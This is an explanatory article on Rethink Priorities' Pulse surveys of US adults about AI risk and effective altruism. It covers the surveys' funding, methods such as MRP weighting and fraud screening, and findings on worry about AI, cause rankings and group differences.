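# Pulse: Rethink Priorities' survey of US public attitudes to AI risk and effective altruism

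## Who created Pulse, who paid for it and who uses it

Pulse is a repeated online survey of adults in the United States. It asks how much people worry about artificial intelligence, how they rate AI risk compared with causes such as cancer research and climate change, and whether they have heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research organisation, runs the survey and has published two rounds of results, from 2024 and 2025. The survey is by the researchers David Moss and Jamie Elsey (who signs online posts as "Jamie E").

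Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018. They thought too few organisations were doing the comparative research that donors need to decide where to give, according to *Rethink Priorities* (Rethink Priorities, Davis and colleagues, 2025). The organisation now works on animal welfare, global health, AI and public opinion, much of it for outside funders and charities. It put its core budget for 2026 at $7.5 million.

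Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a community of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the most effective ways of doing good. They tend to favour problems they think other donors neglect, such as global poverty, factory farming, pandemics and advanced AI. Pulse uses "AI risk" to mean the danger that advanced AI could severely harm humanity, for instance through a catastrophe or an AI takeover. It covers biased algorithms and lost privacy separately, under "AI ethics".

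### From a monthly plan to two waves

Rethink Priorities was polling people about EA before it had a regular survey. It questioned US students in early 2021 together with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. In April 2022 it repeated and extended the exercise with a general sample of 6,130 people, described in Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?*

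That September, Moss and Jamie E (2022), in *Announcing EA Pulse, large monthly US surveys on EA*, proposed a more permanent survey of several thousand people every month, on trial for a year. It would repeat a core set of questions to track awareness of EA, support for different causes, and attitudes to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. It would also carry one-off questions for EA organisations that wanted to test things such as a policy or a message. The FTX Future Fund, a grant programme that drew on the wealth behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded the survey. According to Wildeford, the grant paid for 30% of a full-time post, the cost of running the survey and payments to respondents.

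Alexander Saeri, an early reader, questioned whether attitudes would change fast enough to justify monthly polling. He had helped to survey 1,700 Australians every three weeks for about 15 months during the COVID-19 pandemic, and he warned that serving many research users at that speed can wear a team out. Moss agreed that fundamental attitudes would hardly shift from one month to the next, but said that awareness of a little-known subject might, for instance after a burst of press coverage. Moss also said that frequent rounds would let organisations get answers to urgent questions.

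Pulse lost its funding when FTX collapsed in November 2022, before the survey had started. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive, had publicly promoted EA, so the collapse was also the kind of blow to EA's reputation that the survey's designers wanted to measure. They did not find new funding until September 2023. In *Re-announcing Pulse*, Moss and Jamie E (2023) reported one year of funding from a source they did not name, and cut the schedule from monthly to quarterly to make the money last. They acknowledged that, because of the delay, Pulse had missed the FTX crisis and the rise in public interest in AI risk during 2023.

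Smaller polls supply some of the missing data. Rethink Priorities had some pre-test data on both subjects, and in April and June 2023 it asked the public how worried they were about AI, a question it later reused in Pulse. It also polled awareness of EA between May 2022 and October 2023, according to a post that The Nonlinear Library turned into audio. But Pulse itself has no data from before FTX collapsed, so it cannot show how much the scandal changed Americans' views of EA.

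Fieldwork for Wave 1 began in July 2024, ten months after the relaunch. In *Pulse*, the full report on that wave, Rethink Priorities named its funder as Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that directs the giving of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The first findings to appear on the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, were the figures on awareness of EA, which Jamie E and Moss (2024) posted in *Pulse 2024*.

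Wave 2 followed in February 2025, and its results appeared in instalments. The first, *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025), covered awareness of EA. Results on AI came out three weeks later.

| Wave | Main fieldwork | Respondents | First results published | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 July to 16 September 2024 | 4,890 | 27 November 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2 | February to April 2025 | about 5,600 | 22 August 2025 | not named in the forum posts |

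It is unclear who paid for Wave 2. In their review of 2025, Rethink Priorities and colleagues listed it without a sponsor, but credited Open Philanthropy with supporting a separate series of surveys on large language model use.

The original schedule would have produced twelve rounds in the trial year, and the quarterly schedule would have produced four. Rethink Priorities has run two, about half a year apart. In September 2025, Jamie E and Moss (2025) wrote in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* that they expected a third wave before the end of that year and hoped it would settle whether worry about AI was levelling off. No published third wave had been found by December 2026. The survey team's list of new projects for 2026 included work on the branding of EA and on "digital minds" but no further round of Pulse, although the $355,000 the team sought for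 its core needs might cover one. The latest published results found are from early 2025, and any trend must be judged from one comparison between the two waves and from scattered earlier polls.

### How a question gets into the survey

Moss and Elsey invited requests for questions in 2022 and again in 2023. Moss expected EA organisations and decision-makers to be the main users, and said their priority requests would shape the exact contents. Moss and Jamie E explained that space was limited because answers get much worse once a survey passes a certain length. With fewer rounds to fill, they preferred questions that somebody would want repeated. One-off questions could go into separate surveys if there was money for them. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* nevertheless lists some topical subjects, including changes in people's plans to donate after the US government cut its foreign aid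 agency, USAID, and reactions to different messages about animal welfare.

The clearest published example of a request comes from Wave 1, when someone the report does not identify wanted to know what Americans think of a "10% pledge". Giving What We Can, an organisation in the EA movement, asks people who are well off by world standards to promise a tenth of their income to effective charities. Half the respondents read a statement saying that even average US incomes are high in global terms, so most Americans could give 10% to help people in poor countries, and that doing so would be morally good. More people disagreed than agreed, and strong disagreement was over three times as common as strong agreement. Rethink Priorities cautioned that this wording was more forceful than real pledge organisations' appeals, so the answers are a poor guide to how people would respond to those appeals.

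Other requested questions may never be published. When Saeri asked in 2022 whether the data and materials would be open to other researchers, Moss was optimistic about the core questions but said that requests from particular decision-makers might be confidential. Most of the survey team's projects are private commissions, and Rethink Priorities has a long list of research that it has not had the capacity to publish. For Wave 1, the organisation states that an online appendix contains all the survey's questions, so readers can at least check for any that the report leaves out.

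Saeri also worried about who chooses the questions on "attitudes towards EA". He pointed out that organisations tend to manage what they measure, so whoever chooses the questions has some say over what the movement will try to change.

### Evidence that anyone acted on the results

In *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?*, a summary for Rethink Priorities' newsletter, Jacomassi recommended the Wave 2 findings to grant-makers who want to know which causes appeal to donors, to EA organisations working on their outreach, and to policymakers looking for messages that both parties' voters might accept. It is harder to establish whether these groups have used the findings.

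Vasco Grilo, a regular commenter on the EA Forum, asked Elsey how Pulse had changed the decisions of Rethink Priorities and of funders. Elsey replied that each wave had included a handful of questions for funders or charities, who later said the answers were valuable. The team had mostly trusted their judgement and had not tried to model that value. He had seen the findings, especially those on AI, appear in wider discussions. The low figures for awareness of EA had surprised people at several organisations, including his own, and had come up in conversations about how to build the movement. He conceded that repeating the awareness questions might teach people less each time, but thought the whole series could become more valuable as trends became visible.

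Grilo replied that he would still like to hear of concrete decisions that Pulse had significantly influenced. Its impact seemed to him less tangible than that of Rethink Priorities' research on particular causes, though he said he might know too little about movement building. His response was fair, because Elsey had described interest and good feedback but had not pointed to a grant or programme that would have gone differently without the survey.

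James Herbert, a co-director of EA Netherlands, the national organisation for the Dutch EA community, wrote that the low US awareness figures had prompted his team to commission research on the Netherlands. They had already moved some resources into reaching new audiences, because the US data suggested that the bottleneck might be too few people hearing about EA.

Herbert and mariekedev (2026) report in the organisation's annual review, *EA Netherlands*, that it then hired two marketing agencies in 2025, spending about €18,000 of its roughly €197,000 in operational spending, and that the number of people completing its introductory course rose from 36 to 87. They attribute the strategy to a broader conclusion that the organisation's programmes worked well but reached too few people, so Pulse was only part of the reason for it. The Dutch study, which the organisation commissioned from Rethink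 Priorities, gave an early estimate that 0.5–1.5% of people in the Netherlands genuinely know of EA.

The percentage is small, but the two directors estimated that it amounts to between 89,000 and 267,000 people, compared with about 750 active members. They concluded that reach was not yet what held the community back. They would keep spending on reach, but new resources in 2026 would go to courses and events where newcomers meet in person. Herbert's team could not tell from the US figures alone whether to judge their reach against the whole population or against the size of their own community.

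Pulse contributed to at least one decision, by a two-person organisation with a small budget, which partly answers Grilo's doubt. For the large funders he had asked about, the evidence is still Elsey's report that they gave positive feedback. Rethink Priorities said in late 2025 that it was building a system to trace the effects of its research and planned to present the results in 2026.

### The survey's ties to the movement it measures

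Rethink Priorities is part of the effective altruism (EA) community, one of the subjects of its Pulse survey. One of its survey team's tasks is to help that community anticipate and limit risks to its reputation. When Moss and Jamie E announced the survey, they hoped to learn which groups "our outreach efforts" were missing or putting off, which suggests that they saw themselves as part of that outreach.

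Coefficient Giving, which funded Wave 1, also had a stake. It says it has supported AI safety since 2015, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* names the EA community as another beneficiary. The funder is a client of Rethink Priorities on other projects, and Pulse asked respondents whether they recognised its former name, among others. The Dutch case is also linked to Coefficient Giving. Herbert has written that most of the money for building the EA movement comes from Coefficient Giving through the Centre for Effective Altruism, and his organisation applies to the Centre for grants.

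This background doesn't make the figures wrong, but it may well have affected the choice of questions, their wording and the interpretation of the answers. In the Wave 1 report, for example, Rethink Priorities described low awareness of EA but "high receptivity" to its ideas, and saw room for growth. The respondents had just read a short description of EA as the use of reason and evidence to do good, which mentioned no criticism. An unsympathetic pollster would have written a different description and might well have got a less favourable response. Rethink Priorities itself warned that describing causes differently could change their ratings substantially.

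However, Rethink Priorities publishes the wording of its main questions. Its Wave 1 report also went through the disclosures proposed by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, including who paid for the survey, how respondents were recruited, and how many were excluded and why. Respondents learned the survey's topic only after they had entered it, which made it harder for enthusiasts to self-select. Rethink Priorities also published many results that supporters of effective altruism (EA) would not have wanted. An estimated 69% of US adults would rather support donations to cancer research than to global health, and respondents reacted badly to the 10% pledge. Although 12% claimed to have heard of EA, Rethink Priorities checked those claims and reported awareness of 1–2%.

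Pulse has had little outside scrutiny. The credits of the Wave 2 posts list only people from Rethink Priorities, with Elsey as analyst and writer and Moss as editor and reviewer.

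## How answers from an online panel become national estimates

Pulse's national figures are based on answers from people who signed up to take online surveys for money. For Wave 1, CloudResearch, a company that finds survey-takers for researchers, recruited them from opt-in panels, whose members are volunteers rather than a random sample of the population. Respondents agreed on a payment before starting but did not yet know the topic.

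Rethink Priorities gave CloudResearch quotas, or target numbers, for age, sex, race, household income, region and education. It took these from the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, and added a quota for political party based on Gallup polls. Quotas control how many people from each group take part, but not whether they are typical of that group. For example, the 70-year-olds on an online panel may be unusually comfortable with computers for their age.

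The questionnaire ran on the survey software Qualtrics, in English only. Adults who read little English could not take part, so the final estimates treat them as if they would answer the same way as English readers with the same demographics.

### Different questions for different people

Some questions went to only a random subset of respondents. In Wave 1, 60% said how much they supported donations to each of ten causes, and the other 40% rated how important the same causes were. Half of respondents were asked about the 10% pledge, and the other half guessed what share of the world's households had a lower income than their own.

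In Wave 2, Jamie E and Moss showed statements about AI to 2,818 people, about half the sample. Half of these people read a statement that ethical problems such as biased algorithms should take priority over more speculative harms. The rest read a version that expressed concern about the ethical problems without comparing them to speculative harms.

Splitting the sample keeps the questionnaire short and allows a fair test of wording. Each respondent sees a version chosen at random, so the two groups should be alike apart from random variation, and a clear difference in their answers can be attributed to the question. However, fewer people answer each version, which makes the estimates less precise. The margin of error on a 50% result would be about ±1.4 percentage points in a simple random sample of 4,890 people, and about ±2.0 points with half as many.

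### The people who dropped out or failed the checks

Of the 8,034 people who entered the Wave 1 survey, 4,890 made it into the results.

| Stage | People left | Lost | Reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 8,034 | – | – |
| Initial checks | 5,627 | 2,407 | Failed basic attention checks, or quit |
| Automated screening | 5,207 | 420 | Flagged as possible bots, duplicates or frauds |
| Answer checks | 4,890 | 317 | Repeatedly missed items that nearly everyone should pick, or repeatedly picked invented ones |

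In total, 39% of entries were lost, but this is not a fraud rate, because most of the loss happened at the initial checks, where Rethink Priorities counts people who failed together with people who left. Some may have left because the subject bored them, and hiding the topic until they entered could not prevent that.

The answer checks could also distort the sample slightly. Some real Americans claim to have heard of things that do not exist, and removing those who do this most makes such claims less common in the sample than among the public.

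### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Even with quotas, the final sample does not match the population exactly. Rethink Priorities corrects most of its main estimates with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), a method that pollsters also use to forecast elections.

The first step is the regression, a statistical model that estimates how answers vary with people's characteristics. Rethink Priorities used state, region, age, education, household income, sex, race and party, along with the Republican share of each state's vote in the 2020 presidential election. The model also lets the effect of education differ by age, and the effect of sex differ by race.

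These characteristics combine into a huge number of narrow groups, or cells, such as Republican women in Wyoming aged 25–34 with a degree and a middle income. Many cells contain one respondent or none, so the regression is "multilevel", which means that it relies less on the answers from a small cell and more on the pattern across similar cells.

Poststratification then weights the model's prediction for each cell by the cell's share of the US adult population. If N is the number of US adults in a cell and p is the model's prediction for that cell, the national estimate is the sum of N × p over all cells, divided by the total number of US adults.

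An invented example with two cells shows the effect. Suppose a sample is 60% graduates, 50% of whom worry about AI, and 40% non-graduates, 30% of whom worry. The raw result is 0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 30% = 42%. If the population is really 35% graduates and 65% non-graduates, the corrected result is 0.35 × 50% + 0.65 × 30% = 37%. The estimate falls because graduates, who worry more, now count only in proportion to their share of the population.

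The population counts in Pulse come from the American Community Survey's five-year file for 2022. The Census Bureau does not ask people which party they support, so Rethink Priorities fitted another multilevel model to predict party from demographics, and used it to divide each cell into Democrats, Republicans and Independents. It carried the uncertainty of those predictions through to the results. The estimates still depend on the panel, because population counts cannot correct for any differences between, for example, young Republicans who take online surveys and other young Republicans.

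For some results, such as comparisons of how people rate two causes, Rethink Priorities uses simple weighting, which takes less computing than MRP when a question has many answer options. Each respondent gets a weight, and a procedure called raking adjusts the weights one characteristic at a time until the sample matches the population. Raking needs only the overall totals for each characteristic, and the party totals come from a three-month average of Gallup polls. Unlike MRP, raking cannot make predictions for cells that have no respondents.

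### The meaning of the 95% intervals

Both methods produce an estimate with a 95% interval, the narrowest range that holds 95% of the probability according to the model. The interval accounts for chance in who answered and for uncertainty in the model's estimates. Intervals for weighted results are also wider because weighting reduces precision.

The intervals rest on the assumption that, within each cell, panel members answer as other people would. They do not account for errors from this assumption, question wording or insincere answers. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the full uncertainty is greater than its margins of error.

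Pollsters disagree about whether such intervals should appear at all. In the conference talk *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) quoted a statement by the American Association for Public Opinion Research that a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is "misleading". The association's code does allow measures of precision, though, if the pollster describes the model in detail and explains how its assumptions were validated. Pulse describes its model in detail, but the Wave 1 report offers little validation of the assumptions beyond a comparison with the polling company YouGov. Both estimated that 54% of Americans had given to charity in the past year. The match is only mildly reassuring, since YouGov also uses an opt-in panel and may have the same biases.

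### What demographics cannot correct

People who earn money from online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education. If that makes them less worried about AI, Pulse will understate public worry. But they might also fear losing income because AI threatens online piecework, which would lead Pulse to overstate it. Neither MRP nor weighting would correct these errors, because Pulse does not adjust for technology use.

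In the toy example, 30% of non-graduates on the panel worry. If the true rate among all non-graduates were 45%, the right national figure would be about 47%. The correction from 42% to 37% would then move the estimate further from the truth, because it gives more weight to the group that the panel represents badly.

Real surveys have the same problem. Langer cites eight studies in which statistical adjustment did not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate, and others in which even the relationships between answers differed from those in random samples. Pew Research Center, which runs its own randomly recruited panel, notes that some recent election polls were far off even with random samples, because of poor weighting.

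The direction of the bias for Pulse's AI questions is unknown. A moderate bias probably wouldn't erase a large gap between two answers, but it might make a precise percentage wrong.

### Bogus respondents

Some panel members only want the reward and do not try to answer truthfully. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people swap advice on getting into paid surveys. Pew compared ways of screening respondents in circumstances close to Pulse's. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied 11,114 opt-in respondents whom CloudResearch supplied in November 2024, two months after Pulse's Wave 1 closed. CloudResearch obtained them through a marketplace that sells access to many panels. To allow the comparison, Pew let everyone finish the survey.

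One method used trap questions. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew made up. Altogether, 18% gave at least one impossible answer. CloudResearch's screening system, Sentry, flagged nearly half the sample, so Pulse's loss of 39% does not look extreme by comparison.

Mercer found that screening helped. Before screening, 7% of respondents answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things. Removing those who failed the trap questions cut this to 1%, and Sentry cut it to 2%. The tendency to pick whichever answer came first also fell by about half. Pulse's invented items work much like Pew's traps, but Pulse removes people only for repeated failures, while Pew's test removed them for one. Pulse's rule is therefore less likely to remove honest people who make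 a single mistake, but it probably lets more careless ones through.

Screening did not always make the results more accurate, because it cannot make the genuine members of a panel typical of the country. The unscreened sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump won by about two points. Harris led by three points after the trap questions and by six after Sentry. Harris supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and bogus respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump had offset the excess. Pulse adjusts for party, which Pew did not do here, so this error should affect Pulse less.

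Both methods more often flagged people who said they were young or Hispanic, and Mercer thinks many of those claims were false. Pulse's estimates for young and Hispanic adults therefore warrant more caution than its national averages.

### AI-generated answers

AI agents can now fill in surveys by themselves, but researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) checked their tests for AI agents on 211 people who took the survey in person, and 2.4% failed. The failure rate was 10.8% on CloudResearch's Connect platform and 41% among respondents whom CloudResearch recruited from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These two samples had only 205 and 100 respondents, and humans who paste in text could also fail.

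*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a larger study led by Andrew Gordon of the survey company Prolific, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found agents in 11–16% of Mechanical Turk responses and in no more than 1% elsewhere. The flagged responses resembled older bots more than modern AI. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI agent could pass standard survey checks, objected that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not released the tool.

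In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate fails to distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with an answer from agents that run panel accounts on their own, which is much harder to do. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Chatbot help does seem fairly common. In a pilot for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), about a quarter of Prolific respondents admitted using AI in their survey work, though only for small language revisions.

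Both prevalence studies found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst source, and Gordon's study found that the quality of human answers varied between platforms far more than agents could explain. Panels that recruit their own members did best, and marketplaces that pool many panels did worst. It therefore matters which panels CloudResearch used for Pulse, but Rethink Priorities does not name them.

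The agents tested in 2026 are a bigger concern for any future wave than for Pulse's existing data, which ends in April 2025. They could especially distort answers to questions about AI. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether it was ethical to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the tests, compared with 1.04 among those that passed.

### Rare answers

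Bogus answers distort an estimate most when the true number is small. If 3% of a sample tick "yes" to everything, a view that half of the honest respondents hold would come out at 51.5%, but something true of only 1% of them would come out at about 4%, four times the real figure.

Errors like this have made headlines. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked people are learning the wrong lesson* describes a YouGov poll in which a sizeable share of young Americans appeared to doubt the Holocaust. When Pew surveyed a random sample, it found very few who did.

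Few people know of effective altruism, so false claims of awareness could inflate the estimate. Rethink Priorities therefore asks Pulse respondents who say they have heard of the term to explain it. This check removes most false claims but leaves few people to count, since one percent of the Wave 1 sample is about 49 respondents. Rethink Priorities warns that the estimate could change noticeably if the panel happened to include a group of people who know the movement well.

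### Comparing two waves

Pulse surveys a new sample of people in each wave, a design known as a repeated cross-section. This can show that the national average has moved, but not which people changed their minds. Jamie E and Moss describe a slight shift between the waves from worrying "only a little bit" about AI to worrying "a fair amount". The totals fit that description, but they would also fit a larger number of people changing their answers, some towards more worry and some towards less. Distinguishing between the two would require surveying the same people again.

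The design has an advantage for an opt-in survey because an error that makes every wave two points too low cancels out when one wave is subtracted from another. This works only if the error stays the same, and it may not if the supplier draws on different panels or the screening changes. Langer recounts how YouGov's surveys for the Bible Society seemed to show more young people going to church. YouGov later found that it had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly, and that fraudulent respondents had shifted the key result by a few points. Many of the changes between Pulse's two waves are no bigger than that shift.

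Even if attitudes really changed between two waves, it would take more waves to tell whether the change was part of a steady rise, a single jump or a temporary bump. The cause would be even harder to find. Between the waves, the United States elected a new president, the government announced cuts to foreign aid, and AI products continued to spread. All of this reached the whole country at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

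Rethink Priorities has also published less about how it ran Wave 2. The forum posts give the dates, the approximate sample size and the characteristics used in the adjustment, which are largely the same as before. They omit the panel supplier, the quotas, the number of people who failed each check and the edition of the census data. Without those details, outsiders cannot rule out that a small difference between the waves came from a change in the survey itself.

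## What Americans told Pulse about AI

US adults tend to agree that AI could endanger humanity, but most do not worry about it much day to day. Rethink Priorities asked them how much they worry about AI, how far they agree with statements about it, and how they rate AI risk compared with other causes.

### Worry in daily life

In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could mean how likely people thought the disaster was, how bad they thought it would be, or how anxious they felt. In April that year, it therefore asked 2,444 adults how much they worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. It repeated the question in June 2023 and later in both waves of Pulse.

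| Answer | April 2023 | Wave 1 (2024) | Wave 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot | 7% | 11% | about 15%, with the row below |
| Nearly all the time | under 1% | 3% | – |

The share who worry at least "a fair amount" rose from 28% in April 2023 to about 40% in Wave 1 and 44% in Wave 2. The reason is unclear, and Moss told a reader of Jamie E and Moss's Wave 1 post that the surveys had not examined it. He said that people had mentioned warnings from technology experts, the *Terminator* films, and a sense that AI was learning faster than humans could handle in separate answers about extinction from AI.

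Rethink Priorities uses the probability of superiority to express a change across all five answers as one number. This is the chance that a person drawn at random from the later survey worries more than a person drawn at random from the earlier one, with a tie counting as half. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) gives the formula as the share of pairs where A > B plus 0.5 times the share where A = B. If nothing has changed, the result is 0.5.

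The table has enough data to calculate the probability of superiority for April 2023 and Wave 1. Each possible pair has one person from 2023 and one from Wave 1, in 2024. In April 2023, 27% of people did not worry at all, and about 82% of Wave 1 respondents worried more than that, which accounts for 0.27 × 0.82, or 22% of all pairs. The 44% who worried only a little in 2023 add 0.44 × 0.41, or 18%, and the other answers add about 3%. So the Wave 1 respondent worries more in about 43% of pairs, ties in 29%, and worries less in 28%. The probability of superiority is 0.43 plus half of 0.29, or about 0.58, which matches the published figure.

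For Wave 2, Jamie E and Moss reported values of 0.59 against April 2023 and 0.57 against June 2023. They took these to mean that 57–59% of US adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. That is wrong, partly because the values include half of the pairs in which both people gave the same answer. Without those ties, the 2025 respondent was more worried in only about 45% of pairs with an April 2023 respondent. Each survey also questioned different people, so the values don't show how many adults became more worried. The totals in the table could result from as few as 15% of adults moving to a higher answer while everyone else's answer stayed the same.

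Between the two waves of Pulse, the probability of superiority for worry about AI was just 0.51, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.52. Jamie E and Moss suggested that worry might be levelling off as people got used to AI. If worry had kept rising at its earlier pace over the roughly seven months between waves, the value would have been about 0.53, so the slowdown is probably more than chance.

The earlier rise is less certain than it looks, however. Both 2023 polls recruited people through Prolific, and the June poll set no quotas, whereas Wave 1 used CloudResearch's panels. If CloudResearch's respondents were already more worried than Prolific's, the switch would make worry appear to rise.

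Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) offers a partial check, because Pew has asked its randomly recruited panel a similar question since 2021. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. A year later, midway through Pulse's Wave 1, it was 51%. Worry may still have grown over that year, because people can become more worried without changing which feeling is stronger. But if part of Pulse's increase came from the change of panel, the slowdown between the waves was smaller than it appears.

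The April 2023 poll also suggests that online surveys may understate worry about AI. Where answers differed by internet use, people who went online less often tended to be more concerned. The national figures changed little when Rethink Priorities adjusted for internet use, but no online poll can reach people who are never online.

### Agreement with statements about AI

In Wave 2, respondents rated statements on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers meant agreement. Each person saw only one of the two statements about ethics.

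| Statement | What it argued, in short | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | AI raises concerns such as biased algorithms and violations of privacy | 1.4 |
| Danger | Advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity and calls for research, oversight, regulation or even a pause | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation | Ethical problems such as bias should be a bigger focus than more speculative harms | 1.0 |
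| Acceleration | AI development should speed up to gain the benefits, instead of focusing on the risks | −0.3 |

The averages had hardly changed since Wave 1, apart from a very small increase in support for acceleration. Opinion on acceleration was close to neutral, at −0.3, and the wording may have made it look more negative than it was. The statement set fast development against strong safeguards, so someone who wanted both would have had to reject it.

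The danger statement has a similar problem, since it combines a claim about AI with several remedies. Someone who wants more research but opposes a pause could agree with it, as could someone who wants all development to stop. When Rethink Priorities asked about remedies separately in April 2023, 70% of adults wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but only 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research. 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. The average of 1.2 suggests broad sympathy for caution, but it doesn't show which measures the public would accept.

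Support for even a single remedy can vary with the wording of the question. YouGov found 58–61% support for the pause. One version of its question told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for it. Rethink Priorities told respondents that "some" leaders had signed, and included the view of others who disagreed.

In Wave 1, respondents who agreed more strongly with the danger statement also tended to agree more strongly that ethics should come before speculative harms (a rank correlation of 0.49, on a scale from −1 to 1). Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk and campaigners for AI ethics, by contrast, have sometimes dismissed each other's concerns as a distraction. Agreement with the acceleration statement correlated negatively with both statements, at −0.34 with danger and −0.18 with ethics.

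Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, which could inflate the 0.49. This tendency cannot be the whole explanation, because those people would also have agreed with acceleration.

Pulse tested this further in Wave 2 with two versions of the ethics statement. Removing the comparison with "speculative" harms raised average agreement from 1.0 to 1.4 and strengthened the correlation with the danger statement. Jamie E and Moss concluded that the public cares about both kinds of harm.

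Since the split was random, the wording must have caused most of the difference, but it is harder to say which part of the wording was responsible. The longer statement included an extra claim, which gave people another reason to disagree. Average agreement was still clearly positive when the statement put ethics first. People may have agreed with both that statement and the one about danger because they did not consider a threat to humanity "speculative". The experiment therefore does not show which problem they would choose if the government could deal with only one.

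Rethink Priorities also estimated that about 73% of the public in Wave 1, and over two-thirds in Wave 2, agreed more with each risk statement than with acceleration. These figures are again probabilities of superiority, so they include half of the people who rated both statements equally. If 10% did so, for example, 68% rather than 73% would have preferred the risk statement, which is still a large majority.

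### AI risk among ten causes

In Wave 2, AI risk and nuclear weapons had the lowest average support for donations of the ten causes in the survey, according to Jacomassi. Both scored 1.1 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 2.4 for cancer research and 2.2 for mental health.

A separate group rated how important each cause was. AI risk ranked in the bottom half in Wave 1, and the order barely changed in Wave 2. Even the lowest-rated causes, climate change and farmed animal welfare, averaged 7.4 out of 10, compared with 8.9 for cancer research. No cause moved significantly on either measure between the waves, despite the political changes of those months.

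The high scores are weak evidence of priorities, because respondents could call every cause important. AI ranks much lower when respondents have to choose. In April 2023, only 4% of adults picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

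### Differences between groups

Older adults, especially those over 65, agreed more with the statements about risk and were more negative about acceleration. Every age group leaned against acceleration in Wave 1, but by Wave 2 adults aged 18–24 were slightly in favour.

Women worried more than men and were more opposed to acceleration. People on lower incomes also worried more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone poll conducted that April, found similar divisions on a different question. Among women, 51% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, compared with 37% of men. The figure was 59% for people with household incomes under $50,000 and 30% for those with more than $200,000. Because Quinnipiac dials random phone numbers, these patterns are unlikely to be just a result of using online panels.

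After Wave 1, Rethink Priorities noted that Republicans and Democrats rated AI risk as similarly important, and suggested that safety regulation might win support from both. AI risk stood out because Republicans rated most of the other causes lower than Democrats did. The two parties' ratings of AI risk were also similar in Wave 2.

On the other questions, though, the parties differed. In Wave 2, Democrats worried more than Republicans, with Independents in between, and agreement with all the risk statements followed the same pattern. The danger statement is the one that mentions regulation, so it is closer to the policies in question than a rating of importance is. In the April 2023 poll, Democrats were also more supportive than Republicans of a federal regulator, but support for a pause did not vary by party. Democrats and Republicans may agree that AI risk matters but disagree about what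 the government should do.

In their summary, Jamie E and Moss list white adults among the groups that worried more, but in the main text they say non-white adults did. The main text is probably right, because they go on to discuss why Asian American adults worried more than white adults. They found this surprising, since Asian Americans were one of the few groups with a slightly positive view of acceleration.

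### "Concern" and worry in the polls of 2026

Other pollsters have asked about AI since Wave 2. Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults by telephone in March (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and added a question about human survival in its September 2026 poll of the same title. AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Both AP-NORC and Pew use panels recruited at random.

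| Survey | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse, early 2025 | Worry about AI in daily life | 44% at least "a fair amount" |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | How concerned people are about AI | 80% very or somewhat |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat |
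| Labow, September 2026 | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast |

The gap between the 44% and the 80% may not reflect much change in public opinion, because a person who dislikes where AI is heading but seldom thinks about it could truthfully answer both that they are "somewhat concerned" and that they worry "only a little bit". Just over half of Quinnipiac's 80% chose "somewhat".

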